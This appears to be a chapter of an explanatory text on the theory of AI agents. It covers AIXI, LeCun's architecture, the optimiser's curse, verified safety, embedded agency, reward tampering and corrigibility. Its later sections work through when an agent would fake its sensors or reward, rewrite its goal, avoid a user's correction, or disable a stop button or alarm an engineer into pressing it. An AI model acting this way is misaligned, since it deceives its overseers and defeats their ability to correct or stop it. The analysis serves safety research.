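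The utility function also applies only to actions and observations. A designer who wants diamond has to write the goal in terms of readings from scales and cameras, so an agent that can fake its own observations could satisfy the goal without making any diamond.

### What AIXI's optimality amounts to

AIXI maximises expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. Genewein and colleagues say it is optimal in this precise sense. In any particular environment, another agent may do better. A program written for chess will beat a newly started AIXI at chess, because AIXI begins without knowing the rules or even that it is playing a game.

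*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) calls the theory complete because it defines the agent essentially uniquely, and lists Pareto optimality among AIXI's virtues. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

Three years later he co-wrote a paper that greatly weakened these claims. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that every policy, even one that presses the same button forever, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. The class is so large that, for any rival policy that ever behaves differently, it contains an environment that leads both policies to the point where they first differ, and from then on gives the button-presser full reward and the rival none. No rival can therefore do at least as well in every environment.

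Their other results concern the choice of the universal machine $U$, which determines each program's length and therefore its weight. For pure prediction the choice hardly matters, since changing $U$ changes the number of mistakes only by a constant. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, but an agent sees only the consequences of the action it took, so a mistaken belief about the other actions can last forever.

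Leike and Hutter use this to build what they call a dogmatic prior. They start from an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ and any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish. They then define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and gives a reward of zero forever after the first departure. The new mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

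While the agent follows $\pi$, the two parts make identical predictions, so no observation can shift the weight between them. The punishing environment keeps a probability of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is about 95% when $\varepsilon = 0.05$. If values run from 0 to 1, departing from $\pi$ has an expected value of at most about 0.048, because it earns reward only if the other part is correct. AIXI therefore keeps following $\pi$ as long as the expected value of doing so exceeds 0.05. It maximises expected reward correctly throughout, but never learns that the punishment isn't real.

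Leike and Hutter also build a machine that scrambles the agent's actions with a secret string of bits and gives every possible string equal weight. All policies then look equally good to an agent with a finite lifetime. They concede that this machine is unnatural, since its shortest program is longer than the agent's whole life. But nobody has found a principle for choosing a natural one, so they conclude that AIXI is optimal only relative to a choice of machine. The intelligence measure that Shane Legg and Hutter built on AIXI also depends on this choice. AIXI scores highest when measured with one machine but can score close to the minimum when measured with another.

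A designer could write a perfect utility function and still get an agent that runs the press at one setting forever, because its prior makes every other setting look catastrophic. Leike and Hutter mention extra exploration and optimism about the unknown as remedies. Either would make AIXI try actions its prior predicts will be catastrophic, which is acceptable in a game but less so in a building full of furnaces. Genewein and colleagues suggest approximating the ideal predictor by training a network on a lot of data from the environments that matter, so that its predictions depend more on the data and less on the prior.

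### Why nobody can run AIXI

AIXI's formula sums over every program that would print a given sequence. No general method can determine whether a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps will ever print anything, so nobody can compute the sum exactly, only approximate it by adding weight as more programs produce output.

Hutter described AIXI in 2012 as limit-computable, meaning that some program would keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, though nobody could tell when it had settled. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is not limit-computable, for two reasons. First, actions can tie. Suppose that after a year of computing, two actions have estimated values of 0.73121 and 0.73120. Their true values may be exactly equal or differ in the fiftieth decimal place, and a program that must choose the better action may switch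 between them forever. Second, Hutter's usual definition of value for an agent with an unlimited lifetime counts only histories that never end, and checking that a history never ends is harder than checking that it lasts another thousand steps.

Both problems have a remedy. The agent can accept any action whose value is within a small margin of the best, and its designers can define value step by step so that it no longer depends on the agent surviving forever. With both changes, the agent is limit-computable. Leike and Hutter consider this the minimum for a useful ideal, because engineers cannot approximate an agent that no program can approach.

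Hutter's own computable version, AIXItl, considers only policies that a program of at most $l$ bits can compute in at most $t$ steps per cycle. Its running time per cycle is of the order $t \cdot 2^l$. Even for programs of only 100 bits, $2^l$ is about $10^{30}$. Each candidate program must output an estimate of its future reward, and AIXItl follows the one with the highest estimate. It considers only programs with a proof that they never overestimate their reward, since otherwise it could select a program for an inflated estimate.

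MC-AIXI-CTW, a more practical relative of AIXI, replaces the mixture over all programs with a predictor borrowed from data compression. It also replaces the full tree of possible futures with a random sample of them, an approach that had recently succeeded in computer Go. Hutter reports that the same agent learned noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a version of Pac-Man by trial and error, without being told the rules.

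Programs that know the rules have achieved much more. In chess, the world model and the test for checkmate are both exact, so a planner can err only in estimating positions it doesn't have time to search. A press operator's machine, by contrast, has to learn how the chamber behaves, and any goal more ambitious than a number on a scale has to be defined in terms of what the machine has learned.

### LeCun's fixed cost and trainable critic

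Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed an agent with six modules, described in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022). A perception module estimates the state of the world, an actor proposes sequences of actions, a world model predicts the results, and a cost module computes a single number that the agent tries to keep low. A short-term memory stores states and costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task at hand.

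The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and computes immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or a violation of rules its designers have coded. The critic is a network trained to predict the future intrinsic cost. Planning needs both because the world model can predict only so far ahead, and the critic has to estimate the cost beyond that. The critic is learned, so only the intrinsic cost is a written goal. If the critic has wrongly learned that a hairline crack in the chamber does no long-term harm, the agent will neglect cracks, and reading the intrinsic cost will not reveal why.

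In LeCun's design the modules are differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change in each action would change the predicted cost. It can then improve a plan by repeated small adjustments instead of trying thousands of alternatives at random.

In the world model, an encoder turns a segment of video into a short internal code, and a predictor learns to produce the code of the next segment. The encoder can drop details that are hard to predict and don't matter to the task, such as leaves moving in the wind when the task is driving. If training rewarded only accurate prediction, the encoder could give every scene the same code, so training also rewards codes that carry a lot of information about the scene. Stacking several such models lets the agent plan on several scales. In Meta AI's example, a high-level plan to make crêpes sets conditions such as "the ingredients are mixed",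 and a lower level finds the hand movements that meet them. However, a goal can't score details the encoder has dropped. If the codes omit a faint tint in a diamond, a cost function defined on them can't distinguish that diamond from a colourless one.

In 2025 Meta researchers tried this kind of planning on robot arms with V-JEPA 2, a world model that had learned mostly from internet video and then from less than 62 hours of robot video. They set a goal by supplying a photograph of the desired result, and the planner looked for actions whose predicted outcome had a code close to the photograph's. The arms picked up and moved objects in two laboratories where the researchers had collected no training data. The formula for the goal measured only the distance between the two codes, so which outcomes counted as close depended entirely on the learned encoder.

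LeCun claims more broadly that such agents would be controllable, because they can only do what lowers their cost. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, replied that this holds only if somebody solves the hard technical problem of what to write in the intrinsic cost. Energy use and damage are easy to measure, but LeCun also wants his agents to be kind, and nobody knows how to write kindness as code. A designer might train a network to score behaviour for kindness and make it a fixed part of the cost. The planner would then search for plans that score well, including plans unlike anything in the network's training data that the network rates well by mistake.

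One answer to Byrnes is that the cost module would read the world model's internal codes rather than raw camera images, so it could work with something closer to the concept of a person than to a pattern of pixels. But the world model keeps learning, so its codes keep changing, and a cost module that never changes could end up scoring them incorrectly. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* responds to Byrnes by proposing changes to the architecture. LeCun sees safety as an engineering problem like that of aviation, which designers solve by testing and refinement. Aviation improved partly because investigators could study one crash before the next aircraft took off. That method suits an agent whose mistakes are small and visible, but it suits a capable planner less well, because better planning makes errors in the cost module more harmful.

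Meta AI acknowledged in 2022 that much of the design was undefined, including how to train the critic and the configurator.

### How search exploits error

A planner runs into trouble even if its goal is exactly right, because it picks the plan with the highest score, and an unusually high score is often partly a mistake. The effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose every plan would really yield 10 grams of diamond, but errors in the world model add independent normal noise to each score, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1 gram. The average score is still 10. The expected noise in the best of $n$ scores, however, is

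$$\sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability of a value below $x$. The factor $\Phi(x)^{n-1}$ is the probability that all the other plans score lower. Numerically, the integral comes to about 2.51 for 100 plans and 3.85 for 10,000. The machine would expect 12.5 grams after searching 100 plans and almost 13.9 after searching 10,000, and would get 10 either way. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

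Real plans differ in quality, so searching through more of them can find better ones. Suppose the true yields are also normally distributed, with a mean of 10 grams and a standard deviation of 1, independent of the noise. On average, half of the winning plan's estimated lead over the mean is real. The best-scoring of 100 plans would yield about 11.8 grams, compared with the machine's estimate of 13.5. The best-scoring of 10,000 would yield about 12.7 grams, compared with an estimate of 15.4, so the larger search produces more diamond even though the yield falls further short of the estimate.

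That is reassuring only if the errors are mild. Suppose instead that the model is accurate for 999 plans in 1,000, and for the remaining one predicts 100 grams when the true yield is zero. Perhaps it has no data on the chamber above a certain temperature and extrapolates wildly. A machine that searches 100 random plans has a 90% chance of finding no such plan, and its expected yield is about 11.3 grams. A machine that searches 10,000 is nearly certain to find one and choose it, so the extra computing power reduces its yield to zero. Engineers face the same problem when they optimise a system too hard against a learned model of what people like.

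A designer can correct for noise if she knows how large it is. Suppose yields vary as before, with a mean of 10 grams and a standard deviation of 1. A familiar plan scores 12 with a noise of 1 gram, and an exotic one scores 13 with a noise of 3. The best estimate of a plan's yield lies between its score and the mean, and is closer to the mean when the noise is greater. The estimates are 11 grams for the familiar plan and 10.3 for the exotic one, so the machine should choose the familiar plan. An ideal agent such as AIXI makes this correction automatically, since it averages over all the models that fit its observations. But the correction depends on how accurate the prior is, and a machine with a single learned model may not detect that its noise is greatest for the plans with the highest predicted yields.

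Repeating the loop also helps, because if the first step of an exotic plan goes badly, the machine can detect this in the next sensor reading and replan. This doesn't help if the first step has already done permanent damage, such as cracking the chamber.

### Proving that a plan is safe

Another response is to require a proof before any plan runs. David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others set out this approach in 2024 and called it guaranteed safe AI. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and a specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks a proof that the system meets the specification in that model, perhaps with a stated limit on the probability of failure. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on the approach through a programme called Safeguarded AI.

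For the diamond press, the specification might be the formula $\mathsf{G}\,\neg B$, "the furnace is never too hot", over a year of operation. The planner can be a network that nobody understands or trusts, because it proposes a proof with each plan, and checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. Searching more plans doesn't weaken the guarantee, because every plan that passes has a valid proof.

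The guarantee applies only to the model. Suppose the verifier proves that the furnace overheats with probability at most 0.001 if the model is right, and engineers think there is a 2% chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. They can then claim only that the real furnace overheats with probability at most 0.021. Nearly all of that bound comes from doubt about the model, so a better proof would hardly reduce it.

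Critics think this doubt will be overwhelming for most of what people want AI to do. A furnace obeys well-understood physics, but a model of how a new drug affects patients, or of how people respond to a persuasive message, would have to cover things that nobody can describe precisely. Genewein and colleagues, writing about the limits of superintelligence rather than verification, point out that measurements have finite precision and that some complex systems, such as the weather, organisms and economies, can be hard to simulate accurately.

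Supporters reply that a model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen. It can include a range of possibilities, and the verifier can check that the plan is safe in all of them. Sensors can also compare the world with the model while the system runs, and hand control to a simple backup when the two disagree. Both replies are sound for a furnace, where the range is narrow and the backup is to switch off the heat. In a wider domain, a range broad enough to include the truth may rule out every useful plan, and the backup needs its own safety guarantee. A specification also has to define harm in the model's terms. "Too hot" can be defined as a temperature, but defining "nobody is worse off" runs into the problem that Byrnes raised about kindness.

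### Planning from outside the world

All these designs need a world model that includes everything the plan depends on, including the planner itself. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who affects the game by pressing buttons but doesn't live in it. Nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy. But an agent that runs on a real computer can burn the computer that chooses its actions if it pushes the press until the building's wiring catches fire.

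AIXI can represent part of this, because some of the environments in its mixture stop producing observations. But it can't represent surviving an accident as a different agent, such as one with a different goal, because it calculates every future reward as if the same formula, with the same unlimited computing power, will choose its future actions.

A more fundamental obstacle is that AIXI can't consider a world that contains itself or another AIXI, because its mixture includes only computable environments and AIXI is not computable.

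The obvious repair is to model actions in the same way as observations. Wyeth and Hutter define an agent called joint AIXI, which models its whole history of actions and observations as one sequence output by a single unknown program. It then picks the action after which that model predicts the most reward. Researchers had widely assumed that this approach would fail, but hardly anyone had analysed it.

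Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about which world it is in, whereas standard AIXI treats them as free choices that carry no information. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. One describes a rich world, where diamond will appear whichever button the agent presses, and predicts that the agent presses the left button with probability 0.9. The other describes a poor world, where no diamond will appear, and predicts the left button with probability 0.1. Standard AIXI gives both buttons a value of 0.5. For joint AIXI, pressing left would raise the probability of the rich world to 0.9, so it presses left. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning evidential decision theory, and they disagree about whether it is a mistake.

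Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI can fail to learn a very simple environment, in which the action is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the action. Standard AIXI's mixture learns this rule. But for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's mixture never becomes reliably confident that the next reward will match the action, and the probability it gives to the whole run of matching rewards shrinks towards zero. This happens because joint AIXI has to predict the actions as well as the rewards. The sequence of actions is not computable, and the failure to predict it makes the reward predictions worse too.

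Wyeth and Hutter choose the actions in this result adversarially, because joint AIXI's own actions come from a process outside its mixture and they know of no useful guarantee about those actions. So an actual joint AIXI might never produce the bad sequence. Nobody knows whether it would behave well in reasonable environments.

A small change also removes the failure for deterministic environments. Some programs in the mixture stop printing, so the mixture's probabilities for the next reward can add up to less than 1. For example, it might give 0.6 to a reward of 1 and 0.1 to a reward of 0, leaving 0.3 unassigned. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives 0.86 and 0.14. With this change, joint AIXI's mixture can learn any deterministic environment, even with adversarial actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open. *Embedded Universal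 Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes another weakness. Joint AIXI is probably so hard to compute that its interaction with even a simple environment may fall outside the class of histories it can model.

Wyeth and Hutter prefer reflective AIXI, a variant that Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor developed in 2015. Its mixture contains programs that may consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what such programs will do. The oracle avoids paradox by answering at random when any definite answer would make itself false. With the oracle's help, the agent is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so its hypotheses can include a world that contains the agent itself. Some version of the oracle is limit-computable, so a program can approximate the agent with improving accuracy. However, reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power,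 so unlike a finite machine it would gain nothing from a faster processor, and it is unclear how it would treat the chance to improve itself.

Practical planners avoid the mathematics but can still make the same omission. LeCun's intrinsic cost can include damage to the agent, but this deters the agent from overheating the room only if its world model predicts that the heat will damage the computers it runs on, which sit in a rack in the corner. A world model trained on footage of the press may not include the rack.

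## Tampering with the reward, the sensors or the goal

An agent that is part of the world it acts on may have access to the equipment that scores it. For example, suppose the controller for the diamond press is rewarded according to the reading on a scale. It can raise its reward by making more diamond, but also by putting a lead weight on the scale or editing the program that turns the reading into a reward. The last two are reward tampering, which means raising the measured reward by interfering with the process that computes it or with that process's inputs.

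Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering from exploiting a badly written reward. A controller that makes heavy, worthless stones because the formula rewards weight is exploiting the formula without altering the scale or the program. A better formula would prevent this, but no formula would stop a controller that can replace it. This kind of tampering is already possible in some versions of Super Mario, where a bug lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves, so a capable player could write its own score. Animals also tamper with their rewards when they can. In experiments from 1954, rats that could stimulate their own pleasure centres through an electrode kept pressing the button and forgot to eat and sleep.

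### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what an agent like AIXI would do if it could choose its own observations. They imagined a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step the agent sends an action to the world and a small program to the box. The program can change the world's output before the agent observes it, though at first the box changes nothing.

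Let rewards run from 0 to 1, let $p$ be the probability that the agent gives to the box's existence, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. If the agent programs the box to show a reward of 1, it earns 1 whenever the box is real, so this plan is worth at least $p$. If it ignores the box, it earns $\bar r$ in worlds that have one and at most 1 in worlds that don't. The box is therefore certain to be the better choice when

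$$p > p\,\bar r + (1-p), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

A controller that averages a reward of 0.8 from honest work will use the box once it is 83% sure that the box exists. At an average of 0.5, the threshold is 67%. Real thresholds could be much lower, because the calculation assumes that in a world without a box, honest work earns perfect rewards and trying the box earns nothing. An agent that explores can become nearly certain that the box exists, so only an agent that already expects perfect rewards from honest work has no reason to use it.

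Giving the agent a goal instead of a reward doesn't help if the goal refers only to observations. Ring and Orseau consider an agent that scores 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, with the score halved for each step of delay. If actually reaching the goal would take ten steps and the box could display the right observations in three, working toward the goal is worth at most $2^{-10}$ and using the box is worth at least $p \cdot 2^{-3}$. The agent therefore uses the box if $p$ exceeds $2^{-7}$, or about 0.8%. An agent that scores points for predicting its observations also uses the box, to make them predictable. The only exception among the agents Ring and Orseau compared is one that seeks knowledge. It scores points for ruling out hypotheses about the world, and a display that it programmed itself rules out very little, but it scores no points for making diamond.

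The reward maximiser can fake its reward and leave the rest of its observations alone, so it still sees anyone who approaches the box. Ring and Orseau also consider a world that can overwrite the agent's code. In their special case, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program that always takes the same action and sets the box to show nothing. The original agent then earns a reward of 1 at every step for exactly as long as its code survives, so its best behaviour is identical to that of an agent whose only goal is survival. They argue informally that the same holds more widely.

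Everitt and his co-authors built a small version of the box in a gridworld, a simulated world made of squares. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds, and its task is to bring diamonds to a goal area. It sees only four squares at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. One square on the grid adds a fake diamond to the agent's view. The agent earns the most by covering all four visible squares with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. It uses the same camera to find its way, so it loses some information by faking diamonds. That small deterrent would disappear if the reward had a separate camera.

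Since a reward function can depend on the full history, it could reward the agent only while it follows one honest route. Everitt and colleagues note that the route in this gridworld is to step up, step right and then stop. Like Dewey's utility function for copying a given agent, such a reward function has little practical use, because a designer who can write the route into it doesn't need the agent to find it. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) proposed instead that the agent compute its utility from its learned model of the world, so that taping pictures over its lens would only make it less sure how much diamond there was.

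### Would an advanced agent find its own delusion box?

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has good evidence of a box. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would discover that it could tamper, and would do so. In their example, a device displays how well the world is going as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the display and passes the number to the agent as its reward. The agent may suppose that the reward is whatever the device displays, or whatever the camera sees. As long as nobody puts anything in front of the camera, every observation fits both hypotheses. They call the first hypothesis *distal* and the second *proximal*. The rest of the argument needs six premises.

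The argument assumes that an advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as a person does. A person can think of the proximal hypothesis, so the agent will too. An explicit planner that maximises expected reward seeks reward by construction. Many researchers object that a network trained with rewards need not seek reward, but their objection is about what training produces and doesn't apply to such a planner.

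The agent must also weigh the costs and benefits of learning rationally. Let honest work earn 0.8 per step, and let the agent test the proximal hypothesis by holding a card with a "1" on it in front of the camera. If the proximal hypothesis is true, the agent earns 1 at once and can do so for the rest of its life. If it is false, the agent loses one step's reward and goes back to work. With a probability $p$ for the proximal hypothesis and $T$ steps left, the test changes the expected total reward by

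$$0.2\,p\,T - 0.8\,(1-p).$$

If $p$ is 1%, the test is worth running when more than 396 steps remain. A designer could build an agent too cautious to try anything whose result it can't foresee. But such an agent would also miss many useful discoveries, so developers who don't expect tampering have little reason to want one.

The most important premise seems to be that the agent's prior doesn't weigh heavily against the proximal hypothesis. If the agent weights hypotheses by length, as AIXI does, and the proximal hypothesis takes $b$ more bits to describe than the distal one, the test is worth making only when $T$ exceeds $4 \times 2^{b}$. At 10 bits, that is about 4,000 steps. At 100 bits, it is about $5 \times 10^{30}$, and the agent will never run the test. A program that has seen nothing except chess positions may well be in the second situation. "The world is a chessboard and winning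 gives reward" is a short description, whereas the proximal hypothesis would have to describe a planet, a computer on it, and the memory cell that stores the result. But an agent that works in the physical world already has cameras, cables and computers in its model, so pointing to one of these as the source of the reward might take only a few more bits.

The test also has to lose the agent little reward under both hypotheses, and a designer has two obvious ways to make it not worth running. She can make the agent care only about the next few steps, so that it loses more reward by spending a step on the test than it could gain from the result. In the example, an agent with 100 steps left does better to keep working. Or she can stop the agent from learning once she deploys it, so that it can't act on what the test shows. Both would work, but developers want agents that carry out long projects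 and improve as they go. A designer who keeps these abilities has to block every test that loses little reward, including the ones she hasn't thought of.

The next premise is that tampering is possible. Cohen and his co-authors presume that an agent with enough different actions available could probably achieve anything that nobody can give a theoretical reason to rule out. A designer might supply such a reason by sealing the agent in a room with its operator until the task ends and its reward is settled, so that it can't affect the outside world before then. Cohen has designed an agent of this kind, though the design suits an adviser that answers questions better than an agent that runs a factory. Everitt and colleagues also consider isolating or encrypting the reward process, but they expect such defences to fail eventually as agents become more capable.

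An agent that has put a card in front of its camera still risks somebody removing it, and more control over its surroundings always reduces that risk a little further. People would resist the agent taking that control, but the argument's final premise is that a sufficiently advanced agent beats a weaker opponent if winning is possible. One may doubt that any agent will have such an advantage, since its opponents will have machines of their own. The premise holds almost by definition for agents that are advanced enough, so the argument can't be used to predict whether or when such agents will arrive.

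Cohen and colleagues' conclusion is hardest to avoid for an agent that plans explicitly over a long period, keeps learning, acts freely in the physical world, and gets its goal from a signal. Each known way to avoid it removes one of these features. Cohen and colleagues discuss several of these approaches, including planning over short periods, imitating people and being risk-averse, and have concerns about all of them.

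### Rewriting the reward in the gridworld

An agent can also change its reward function instead of its sensors. Everitt and colleagues study this in another version of their gridworld, which has one diamond, two rocks, a user and two squares that store the reward function. One stored number is the reward for each rock in the goal area, and the other is the reward for each diamond there. When the agent steps on a storage square, that square's number switches between −1 and +1. When the agent steps on the user's square, the user sets the numbers correctly, to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The numbers are initially reversed, so the agent gains reward for rocks and loses it for diamonds. The agent starts next to the user, and its natural route to the diamond and rocks crosses the user's square, but it can go around.

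A standard reinforcement learner maximises the sum of the rewards it will actually receive, so its best plan is to set both numbers to +1 and collect everything.

Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested a remedy while designing agents that can rewrite their own code. The agent should score imagined futures with the reward function that it has now. Let $S_t$ be the state of the world at step $t$ and $\Theta_t$ the numbers stored at that step. At step $k$, the standard agent maximises the expected value of the sum on the left, and Schmidhuber's agent that of the sum on the right:

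$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

The agent no longer favors setting the number for diamonds to +1, because it scores the resulting pile of stones with its current numbers, under which each diamond is worth −1.

But the agent's choices will change if its numbers do, and designers have to decide whether it plans for this. An agent that foresees the change predicts that after visiting the user it would start removing rocks from the goal area. That would score badly under today's numbers, so it walks round the user, leaves the storage squares alone and gathers rocks. An agent that ignores the change plans as if it will always pursue today's goal. It sees no reason to avoid the user, so it walks across the user's square, receives the correction and gathers the diamond.

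If the goal area has room for all three stones, the final rewards per step are as follows.

| Agent | What it does | Reward it receives | Reward the designers intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Makes both stones pay, then gathers everything | 3 | −1 |
| Current reward, foresees changes | Avoids the user and gathers rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Current reward, ignores changes | Accepts the correction and gathers the diamond | 1 | 1 |

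The agent that does best by the designers' standard receives the least reward. The agent that foresees changes does even worse than the one that tampers, because it protects a goal that was wrong from the start. The same foresight would have been useful if the numbers had been right and the risk had been that the agent would change them by accident. Everitt and colleagues therefore say the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

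These results depend on three assumptions, which Everitt and colleagues found by drawing diagrams of what can influence what.

The reward function must be *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. It is not private if other people or machines can read it. For example, if a carbon supplier deals only with cooperative machines, a controller might rewrite its goal to look more cooperative.

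The reward function must be *uninformative* about how the world will develop. If a user reacts to a changed reward function in a way that reveals where the best carbon is, an agent that foresees changes might alter its goal to provoke that reaction. An agent that ignores changes does not need this assumption, because it plans as if it will never observe its later reward functions.

The reward function must also be *state-based*, meaning that it scores the state of the world and gives no weight to which reward function the agent will have. A function that awards a point for every day it remains in force would violate this. It would give an agent a reason to prevent changes to the function, even if the agent ignores how those changes would affect its behaviour.

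Under these assumptions, an agent that foresees changes to its reward function can have no reason to influence it except to preserve it, and an agent that ignores such changes has no reason to influence it at all. Everitt and colleagues stress that such a diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot show that one exists.

Designers may also get one of these agents without choosing it. Some learning methods, such as certain variants of SARSA, estimate an action's value from what the agent actually does next, including what it does after an interruption, and tend to take future changes into account. Others, such as Q-learning, assume that the best action will follow and tend to ignore future changes. Everitt and colleagues cite earlier analyses that suggest these tendencies, but do not claim they are guaranteed.

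One drawback of ignoring changes is that an agent whose goal may soon change has no reason to keep its options open, for instance by not crushing stones that tomorrow's goal might value. An agent that treats corrections as evidence about the intended reward would have such a reason. Schmidhuber's remedy also doesn't protect the sensors. If today's formula counts the diamonds in a camera image, a picture of diamonds taped in front of the camera still scores well.

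### When an agent preserves its goal

The agent that walks round the user illustrates a much more general tendency of agents to judge a change to their goal by the goal they already have. For example, a diamond maker that produces 10 grams a day and expects to run for 100 more days might be offered a software update that would make it value graphite instead. After the update, it would make tonnes of graphite and fully satisfy its new standard. But it has to decide before the update, and by its present standard the choice is between 1,000 grams of diamond and none.

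Steve Omohundro argued informally in 2008 that most AI agents would reason this way and try to protect their utility functions. Schmidhuber reached a similar conclusion about his Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. The proof has to use the current utility function, so the machine changes that function only if the change is useful as measured by the current function.

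Hibbard proved a version of this for agents that choose both an action and a successor at every step. The successor is the policy that takes over from the next step, and it may have any goal. The agent picks the pair with the highest expected utility under its current utility function. The result is that it always picks itself as successor. If some other successor $\pi'$ were strictly better than the agent $\pi^*$, then $\pi'$ would have to do better after some observation. But after that observation $\pi^*$ would choose the best available action and successor under the same utility function, so $\pi'$ can't do better.

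Hibbard's argument requires a constant discount and an agent that changes its goal only for a strict improvement, since otherwise it might drift between equally good goals. He also assumes that the environment cannot read or write the agent's program, which overlaps with the privacy assumption and excludes a realistic case. For example, a partner might share its reactor only with machines whose code also assigns value to graphite. If sharing raises the yield from 10 to 14 grams of diamond a day, a diamond maker does better by its original goal if it changes that goal.

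Everitt, Daniel Filan and others compared three kinds of self-modifying agent in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). An agent that scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then has an incentive to install one that gives every outcome the top score. An agent that uses its present function but overlooks the effects of self-modification may change its goal by accident. One that uses its present function and foresees those effects makes only harmless changes. This third design best resists corruption, but it will also resist its designers if they wrote the wrong formula and try to fix it, because its calculation doesn't distinguish corruption from correction.

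Being switched off raises the same difficulty, because a machine that is off makes no diamond. If a controller would make 10 grams in a full day but assigns a 50% probability to an engineer stopping it before it has made any, its expected yield is 5 grams. Disabling the stop button might take an hour and reduce the day's output to 9 grams, but guarantee that output. A controller that maximizes expected yield would then disable the button, even if it placed no value on its own survival.

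In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems about how many goals lead an agent to avoid shutdown, and a simple count conveys the idea. Suppose an agent can end up in any of four states, one of which is being switched off, and its goal gives each state a different utility. The states can be ranked in 24 orders. Being off ranks highest in 6 of them, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other 18. That share rises if the agent can reach more states by staying on. The count treats every order as equally likely, whereas designers choose goals for a purpose, but only an unusual purpose would call for a machine that does best when it is off.

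Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that such results don't prove as much as people use them to prove. An agent won't necessarily pursue power just because power would help it achieve its goals, let alone pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. Thorstad writes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, an agent might find shutdown inconvenient and still accept it.

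The reply to Thorstad is strong for a diamond maker whose utility function only counts diamond, because the machine has no other concerns to hold it back. Thorstad largely grants this, since he finds it easy to see how goals could go badly wrong if designers had to hard-code them as simple formulas, but he doubts that advanced agents will need their goals in that form. As an illustration, he gave the language model GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave moral reasons. That is some evidence that the model understands what people would object to, but a reply to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how an agent would act, and it is no evidence of how a planner that maximises a written formula would act.

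### Paying an agent for being stopped

If a planner resists shutdown because it would lose utility, designers can try to compensate it for exactly that loss. Stuart Armstrong proposed this idea, called utility indifference, and analysed it with Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Corrigibility* (2015). They give the agent a normal utility function $U_N$, which applies if nobody presses the stop button, and a shutdown utility function $U_S$, which applies if somebody does and rewards the agent for switching itself off. Simply joining the two gives the agent a reason to block the button if shutdown is worth less to it than normal operation, and a reason to get somebody to press the button if shutdown is worth more.

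The compensation for an action $a$ is the difference between the two expected utilities:

$$\theta(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed}, a].$$

The agent receives $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S + \theta(a)$ if somebody does. The term $\theta(a)$ makes the expected value the same in both cases, so the value of an action is $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}, a]$, however likely the button press is.

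The controller can leave the button alone, disable it, or release smoke to alarm the engineer. Each of the last two actions reduces the day's diamond yield by a gram. Normal utility is that yield in grams. The table gives each action's total expected utility for a shutdown worth 1, for a shutdown worth 20, and with compensation.

| Action | Chance of a press | Yield if not pressed | Shutdown worth 1 | Shutdown worth 20 | With compensation |
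|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 10 | 5.5 | 15 | 10 |
| Disable it | 0% | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Release smoke | 90% | 9 | 1.8 | 18.9 | 9 |

Without compensation, the controller disables the button in one case and releases smoke in the other. Adding compensation makes the controller leave the button alone, regardless of the value of a shutdown.

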